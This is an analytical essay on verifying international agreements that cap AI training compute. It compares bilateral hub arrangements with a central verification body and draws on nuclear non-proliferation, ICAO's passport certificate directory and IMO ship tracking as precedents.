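Tailored deals also require the powers to know roughly what each host would settle for. If hosts can hide this, they will all claim to be among the most reluctant. The powers would then have to give every host the terms that the most reluctant ones require, and would still have to negotiate forty deals. Attestation only reveals facts about a country's chips, so it doesn't help the powers learn what its government would accept.

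The nuclear non-proliferation regime is probably the closest historical case to two hubs. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) describes it as one treaty supplemented by the superpowers' private deals. Some countries, including Mexico and Peru, joined readily on the treaty's own terms. Others gave up the nuclear option only after a superpower offered protection or made threats. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States stopped the deal by threatening to cut off supplies for a reactor under construction and promising to keep its troops in the country. A few states stayed out of the treaty.

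In that case the superpowers mostly divided the other states between them. If two AI powers did the same, and each checked only its own allies, they would need 41 links, one fewer than a central body would need. But each would have to trust its rival's reports about half the hosts, which defeats the purpose of verification. The superpowers did not rely on each other's reports about their allies. The IAEA inspected the members on both sides, although Verdier calls its reports imperfect. The precedent therefore supports using hubs for bargaining much more than for inspection.

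### What the cost count leaves out

*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) identifies two key properties of such organisations, centralisation and independence. The cost model covers only centralisation, counting the work a body would save by doing it in one place. Independence, which lets the organisation act with some freedom from any single member, can be valuable even when the organisation costs more than the alternatives.

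Disputes are the clearest example. If 300 chips stopped reporting in a host friendly with power B, B might accept the host's explanation of a power cut while A did not. With two hubs, there would then be two official findings and nobody to choose between them. An independent body could investigate and publish its own finding. Neither power would have to accept it, but other states would have better evidence than the word of A or B. Abbott and Snidal also argue that organisations can represent a community and so help states enforce their commitments. A host would probably find it harder to dismiss an accusation made on behalf of forty-two members than one from its patron's main rival.

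A host may also care whether it gets the same terms as its neighbours. The tailored deals that save money in Thompson and Verdier's model could look like favouritism to the thirty hosts that received $1 million instead of $10 million. Once those hosts found out, they might ask to renegotiate, which would reduce the saving. Inspections could cause similar resentment if each power were more lenient with its allies.

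Some evidence proves little until it is combined with other evidence. One power might have satellite images of a new electricity substation, while the other has customs records showing that 5,000 chips never reached their buyer. A central body could connect the two if both powers' intelligence agencies trusted it with what they knew. Rivals with a direct channel could do the same, but each would have to tell the other what it had been watching.

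Changing the rules is harder with separate agreements. To lower a cap on training, two hubs would have to amend 81 of them. Even if each of the forty hosts had a 98% chance of agreeing within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all forty did would be only 45%. An institution would avoid this delay if it could change the cap by majority vote instead of needing everyone's consent, but hosts would have to accept that voting rule when they joined.

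When states share the results of an examination, each is tempted to let others pay for it. If a $15 million examination were worth $1 million to each of forty-two states, it would be well worth doing, but no state would pay for it alone. An institution could charge each member about $357,000. With two hubs the problem is smaller, because each power probably has enough at stake to pay for the whole examination. The hosts would then benefit without paying if the powers published the results, but would get nothing if the powers kept them secret.

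The model's largest omission is probably the hosts' ability to check the powers. In the model, a link costs the same whether one end does the checking or both. Two hubs carry out 82 checks, 80 on the hosts and two on each other. If every host also checked both powers, the total would be 162. A central body needs only 42, so its fixed cost would have to exceed 120*c*, instead of 40*c*, for the hubs to be cheaper. At $0.2 million a check, the threshold rises from $8 million to $24 million. The forty hosts could avoid most of the extra checks by setting up one joint verifier for the two powers, but that verifier would itself be an institution.

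### A treaty with the hardware inside a central body

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty that combines hubs with a central body. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people until it can be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

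An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each member could veto its decisions. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, including tracking chips, coordinating inspections and collecting information. Its director-general could tighten a training limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Changing a limit this way would be much faster than amending 81 agreements, but it would work only if forty other governments accepted limits controlled by the United States and China.

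The six verification methods listed in the draft are on-chip mechanisms, inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of things like power use, declarations of what the chips are doing, and re-runs of declared work. Scher and colleagues think current on-chip technology probably has flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Until the technology matures, they would require continuous monitoring on site or keep the chips switched off. They expect it to take several more years, in line with the earlier estimates.

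The United States and China would also each run their own verification, and the technical body would have to give them all the information it received. Scher and colleagues say they centralise "only those few functions which must be centralized", such as maintaining and clarifying the limits. This arrangement means paying for both a body and two hubs. If the body's data cut the cost of each of the 81 hub links by three-quarters, the total would be 62.25*c* + *I*. With links at $2 million and a fixed cost of $75 million, that is about $200 million a year, compared with roughly $160 million for either arrangement alone. Saving money therefore can't be the main reason for the design. Scher and colleagues say it allows quick decisions and lets each power satisfy itself that the other is complying.

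The body would also be less independent than its size suggests. A challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected site at short notice, would need the consent of every Council member, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. If another member complained about either of them, the accused state would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the matter would go to the Council, where the accused state would have a veto. The other members would have no guaranteed right to the information that the technical body must give the two powers. They would not have to pay for the body either, since only Council members would fund its regular budget.

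### Where the two hardware proposals differ

Besides the FlexHEG devices, Aarne and Petrie want a central body to set standards and keep a registry. They suggest that an international body could oversee production, that each major state could do so independently, or that both could. They say states could do without a registry only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, and if nobody were worried about chips that lacked them. In the cost model, *c* would then be close to zero for every new partner. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on the devices.

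Much of the difference from MIRI's draft is about timing. Scher and colleagues describe what states could do with today's chips, so people have to do most of the verification work. Aarne and Petrie describe a later system in which the hardware could do much of that work. The agreements also cover different things. MIRI's would restrict some kinds of AI research, and its verifiers would interview researchers and place auditors in certain organisations, which no improvement in chips would automate. An agreement that only capped computing could be much cheaper to check.

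Both proposals add some kind of central body and rely on a few major states to do their own checking. Neither has forty hosts checking one another. Even if *c* fell enough to make full pairing affordable, it is not clear that anyone would want it.

### How each side could reply

Supporters of separate arrangements could cite MIRI's draft, because even this elaborate treaty leaves both powers with a veto and a separate verification programme, so the forty hosts still depend on them. The powers might get most of the benefits from two hubs and a regular meeting. States often choose such light arrangements. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, find that informal bodies can substitute for formal ones when states want flexibility, speed, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Abbott and Faude (2020), in *Low-Cost Institutions*, give the example of the Proliferation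 Security Initiative, which states created in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The states did not revise the law of the sea, which left them with no authority to intercept such shipments on the high seas.

An informal body of this kind would suit agreement on report formats or the positions of landmarks, but it looks less suitable for verification itself. Two rivals checking a cap on training want as little ambiguity as possible, and a lack of legal power matters most when a party refuses an inspection.

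A related reply is that the powers could start with hubs and add an institution later. Ansari recommends building governance in layers, with domestic rules first, then bilateral agreements, then a multilateral treaty, and says nuclear governance developed in a similar order. The nuclear record doesn't fit that order neatly. The IAEA's founding conference was in 1956 and the non-proliferation treaty took effect in 1970, both before the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement limiting strategic missiles in 1972. The layered plan may still be sensible for AI, because two powers can start without waiting for forty others. But once the hosts had signed eighty separate agreements, they might be slow to replace them.

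Cost is a weak objection to an institution. At the price used earlier, the forty hosts' 800,000 chips would be worth about $30 billion, and a fixed cost of $75 million a year would add 0.25% of that. Choosing two hubs to save this money makes little sense if even one or two hosts stay out because they can't check the powers, since companies could then move their training to those hosts. Of the arrangements compared here, only full pairing with manual links, at $1.7 billion a year, would cost enough to be a serious obstacle.

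This argument is persuasive if an independent body would bring in hosts that would otherwise refuse. Some hosts might join anyway, because two powers acting together would have more leverage over chip buyers than the United States has alone. A host might also see little gain from a body like the one in MIRI's draft, which could inspect the host's data centres but would need American or Chinese permission for a challenge inspection of data centres in those countries.

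## How passport and ship-tracking networks grew

Governments already run two worldwide systems for checking one another's automatic reports. Border officers use digital signatures to check foreign passports, and merchant ships report their positions by satellite to governments that share the data. Both have many more members than the forty-two states in the cost model, and each check costs very little. If cheap checks removed the need for a common body, states should have been able to run these systems through agreements between pairs of states.

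### Checking a foreign passport

An electronic passport contains a chip that stores the holder's details and photograph, which the issuing state has digitally signed. The signature works like the one on an AI chip's report, except that each state fills the manufacturer's role. The state uses a root key to certify a series of working keys, which it then uses to sign passports. A computer at the border checks each signature in this chain and confirms that the state has not revoked any of the certificates.

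The border computer therefore needs root certificates, working certificates and an up-to-date revocation list from every state whose passports it reads. States can exchange these in pairs, with two governments handing over their root certificates through diplomats and then continuing to send each other new certificates and lists. The passport standard requires a new revocation list at least every 90 days.

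The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the electronic passport standard, opened its Public Key Directory in 2007 to replace much of this bilateral exchange. Each participant uploads its own data and downloads everyone else's. ICAO (2022) says that bilateral exchange becomes "extremely challenging" as more countries issue electronic passports and need fresher data from one another.

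DerMarkar (2025), in *Public Key Directory*, counts 56 bilateral exchanges for eight states and 36,290 for 191, and compares both figures with two exchanges through the directory. This exaggerates the saving, because the bilateral figures are totals for the whole group, while two is the number for each state. The table gives totals for both methods.

| Participants | Deliveries in pairs | Uploads and downloads with a directory |
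|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 16 |
| 110 | 11,990 | 220 |
| 191 | 36,290 | 382 |

The middle column is twice the number of pairs because each state in a pair has to send its data to the other. If 110 participants each issued a revocation list four times a year, they would make about 48,000 deliveries by exchanging lists directly, or 880 uploads and downloads through the directory. Software could handle many of the direct deliveries, for example by collecting each list from the issuing state's website. But each participant would still need somebody to notice when one of the other 109 websites moved, failed or published a faulty list.

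Six states joined on the directory's first day in March 2007, and Germany and the United States followed in November. Eight participants could have handled 56 deliveries, so the founders were probably preparing for growth.

The directory had 110 participants in June 2026, according to ICAO (2026). A contact list from ICAO (2026) includes the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and a few non-state participants, such as the European Union. However, ICAO (2025) reports that more than 160 states issue electronic passports, so more than fifty issuers remain outside. According to DerMarkar, states usually stay out because the directory is too expensive or too complicated, or because bilateral exchange works well enough. Even participants still use some bilateral exchange. In *Access to CSCA and DS Certificates* (CSCA is its term for a state's root authority), ICAO expects most states to combine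 bilateral exchange with downloads from the directory.

Outsiders can also download the directory's contents for free, though ICAO notes that they usually have to do it by hand. A state can therefore benefit from the directory without joining or paying.

### What each new participant costs

The participants share the costs equally. ICAO's *PKD Fee Schedule 2026* (2026) sets a one-off registration fee of $15,900 and an annual fee of $18,421.85. Of the annual fee, $7,209.35 is an equal share of ICAO's own $771,400 budget for the directory, and the rest pays the company that operates the computers. Netrust took over that role from Germany's Bundesdruckerei in 2026, according to Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026).

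| Year | Participants when the year began | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 (the number assumed in setting the fee) | $39,900 |
| 2019 | 63 | $29,853 |
| 2022 | 82 | $25,096 |
| 2025 | 101 | $20,795 |
| 2026 | 107 | $18,422 |

The fee fell because the total rose only slightly, from about $1.8 million to $1.9 million a year, while the number of participants more than doubled.

The operator's prices suggest that adding a participant costs little. Under the 2016 contract, the operator charged each participant $27,000 if there were 50 and $13,350 if there were 100. Both come to roughly $1.35 million, so the second 50 participants added nothing to the total. Under the new contract, whose prices appear in ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026), the total is $1.08 million for 100 participants and about $1.16 million for 125, so each participant added in that range raises it by about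 $3,300 a year. These are prices, not the operator's costs, but a company would be unlikely to offer them if each new participant required much work.

ICAO's own part of the budget grew from about $450,000 in 2016, or about $10,000 from each of 45 participants, to $771,400 in 2026. Inflation and new services explain some of the increase, but it is still consistent with the cost model's assumption that automation saves more on machines than on people.

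Joining also takes work that software can't do. A new participant has to deliver its root certificate by secure diplomatic means, and ICAO loads it in a formal ceremony. ICAO held 24 of these ceremonies in 2025, and a representative travelled to Montreal for 13 of them. According to ICAO (2019), the state may also need to change its laws, decide which agencies are responsible and build a national directory that connects to the central one. This domestic work probably costs the state more than the operator's fee, which it must start paying after 15 months even if the work isn't finished. ICAO pays for volunteer experts to visit states that struggle, though when it set up the scheme it expected to help only one or two states a year.

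### What ICAO leaves to the states

The directory's budget is $1.9 million, under 3% of the $75 million fixed cost assumed in the cost model for an international body. A board of 15 participants governs the directory. ICAO's rules recommend that states join but do not require it. States that do join must upload the data needed to check their passports.

ICAO does not regard the directory as a regulator. Until 2021 it kept certificates that broke the passport standard in a separate section, but now it only tells the state about the problem. According to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2024* (2025), the directory had 101 participants but only 68 revocation lists at the end of 2024. This suggests that about a third of participants were not supplying a current list, despite the rule.

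For its first thirteen years, the directory handled the routine data, and states handled the most sensitive exchange themselves. DerMarkar's instructions for joining in 2016 tell a new participant to send its root certificate securely to ICAO and to all the other participants. States found a shortcut, described in ICAO's *What is a Master List?*, in which one state collects and authenticates other states' root certificates, then signs the list. Any state that trusts the signer can use the list instead of repeating the work.

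In March 2020 ICAO began publishing its own master list, signed under the United Nations' root certificate. By September 2026 the list contained 597 certificates (ICAO, 2026). A state that uses it must still set its own policy on what to trust (ICAO, 2024). But the central body has taken on more tasks over time, starting with those that required the least trust.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a passport gives its holder's real identity. According to ICAO's 2019 paper, the directory guarantees only that the data are unchanged since a particular issuer produced them, and doesn't guarantee the holder's identity. The two Russian military intelligence officers accused of the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury had entered Britain on what British police described as genuine Russian passports in false names. Russia had been in the directory since 2012, and a signature check would not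 have exposed the officers.

### Tracking ships

Long-Range Identification and Tracking (LRIT) began as a security measure after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States pressed for earlier warning of ships approaching its coast. In May 2006 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted the rules as regulation V/19-1 of the Safety of Life at Sea convention. They cover passenger ships, cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage and mobile drilling units on international voyages. Onboard equipment automatically reports the ship's identity, its position and the time, normally every six hours. A government can ask for reports as often as every 15 minutes.

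The reports go by satellite to a data centre chosen by the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Some countries run their own centres and others share one. The European Maritime Safety Agency, for example, runs a centre for the European Union's members and some other countries.

When a government wants to track a foreign ship, its data centre sends a request to the International LRIT Data Exchange, which passes it to the right centre and returns the answer. The exchange finds that centre's address in a distribution plan that the IMO maintains. It keeps message headers for billing and audit, but not the ships' positions. Connecting sixty data centres directly to one another would take 1,770 links, compared with sixty links to the exchange.

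The regulation limits what each government can see.

| Government's role | Ships it can follow |
|---|---|
| Flag state | Its own ships, anywhere |
| Port state | Foreign ships that have said they will enter its ports, unless they are in another state's internal waters |
| Coastal state | Foreign ships within 1,000 nautical miles of its coast, unless they are in another state's internal waters or their flag state's territorial sea |

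The government that requests a report pays for it, and nobody may charge the ship. Search and rescue services get reports free. A ship that reports every six hours sends 1,460 reports a year, so tracking it would cost $365 a year at an illustrative price of 25 cents per report. A government's bill therefore depends on how many ships it tracks, and a new member costs the others nothing unless they want to track its ships.

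A new member has to connect to a data centre and give the IMO the coordinates of its waters and a list of its ports. Each of its ships must also have its equipment tested before entering the system. If the state joins an existing data centre, the exchange doesn't need another connection. Automation has made membership cheap in ship tracking too, though there is no published price list like ICAO's from which to calculate the cost of adding a state.

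The IMO's members included the exchange in LRIT's design from the start, mainly to control who could see which ships. It did not replace an older system of pairs, as the passport directory did, so LRIT is weak evidence that growing membership pushes states towards a common body. It does show that the body can be very modest. The US Coast Guard ran the exchange at first, and the European agency took over in 2011. Koremenos and colleagues describe this kind of centralisation, in which one state can act as the centre.

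In 2006 the IMO appointed the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO) as auditor. IMSO is a small intergovernmental body in London that also oversees satellite services for ships in distress. It reviews the performance, records and charges of the data centres and the exchange, recovers its costs from them, and reports to an IMO committee at least once a year. It can investigate technical and billing disputes, but it has no power to board a ship to check whether a reported position was true.

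### An exchange is not an inspectorate

A technical exchange, such as the passport directory or the ship-tracking exchange, can deliver data from one member to another without judging whether the data are true or having any authority over the sender. An inspectorate, such as the IAEA, has to judge whether members' statements are true, so it needs access to places that members would prefer to keep closed.

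| Power | Passport directory | Ship tracking | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribute members' data to one another | Yes | Yes | Rarely, since most of the data are confidential |
| Audit members' record-keeping | No | Yes, through IMSO | Yes |
| Visit sites to test whether a statement is true | No | No | Yes |
| Formally find that a state has broken its obligations | No | No | Yes, through its board |

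The two cases suggest that a common body still has work to do when checks are cheap and automated. In the passport case, automation created much of that work. Before passports had chips, border authorities exchanged specimen passports so that officers knew what to look for. Digitally signed passports require a constant supply of certificates and revocation lists, which pairs of countries found harder to manage than specimens.

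More than a hundred participants check one another's passports without an inspectorate, so the cases don't support the stronger claim that more members require one. ICAO and the IMO existed decades before these systems, so states only had to give them another task. An AI agreement would have to find a host for its exchange or create one.

The equivalent for AI chips would be a directory of manufacturers' root certificates, reference values and revocation lists, perhaps with an exchange to route requests for location checks. It could be simpler than the passport directory in one respect, because the six chip families in the earlier example would need only a handful of root certificates, whereas ICAO's master list covered 95 issuing authorities at the end of 2025. If the chip directory also cost about $2 million a year, that would equal the cost of a single link in the version of the cost model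 where people do most of the work.

The passport directory is valuable because almost every country wants to check almost every other country's passports. If two powers did all the checking, they would have less need for a shared directory, because each could keep its own copy of the certificates and compare it with the other's. The directory would become much more useful if the forty hosts also wanted to check the powers.

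### Weaker reasons to deceive

A passport office usually wants foreign governments to have the right certificates, because its own citizens may otherwise face delays at the border. It gains nothing by uploading a false certificate, whereas a state hiding a training run benefits if other states believe its false reports. In the Salisbury case, which is closer to that situation, the issuing state itself made the false statement, so a directory could not detect it.

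Shipowners also tend to cooperate, since they need ports to admit their ships and insurers to cover them. But once the cargo was valuable enough, some operators of tankers carrying sanctioned oil began to broadcast false positions over the Automatic Identification System, a separate radio system that ships use to avoid collisions.

The ship-tracking rules also contain exceptions that would seriously weaken an AI agreement. Warships are exempt. A flag state can withhold its ships' positions from coastal states for security reasons, and a captain can switch off the equipment if reporting would endanger the ship. Equivalent rules for chips would let a state leave out its military data centres, withhold reports from its main rival and turn off reporting in an emergency it had declared itself.

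Both existing systems also have other checks. A border officer can question the traveller, and a ship that broadcasts a false position still has to dock somewhere, often after satellites or patrol aircraft have seen it. A chip, by contrast, can stay in a closed building for its whole working life. Reporting failures could also do more harm under a cap on training. If a third of hosts failed to report properly, the cap would probably be worthless, whereas if a third of passport issuers fail to supply a revocation list, border officers may accept a few forged passports signed with a stolen key.

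Rivals can share a directory, and this is the result most likely to carry over to AI verification. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all use ICAO's. Its certificates are public, and it gives nobody control over another country's passports. The two AI powers could probably share a list of chip certificates on the same terms. Sharing a body that also signed firmware would be much harder, because that body would have control over their chips.
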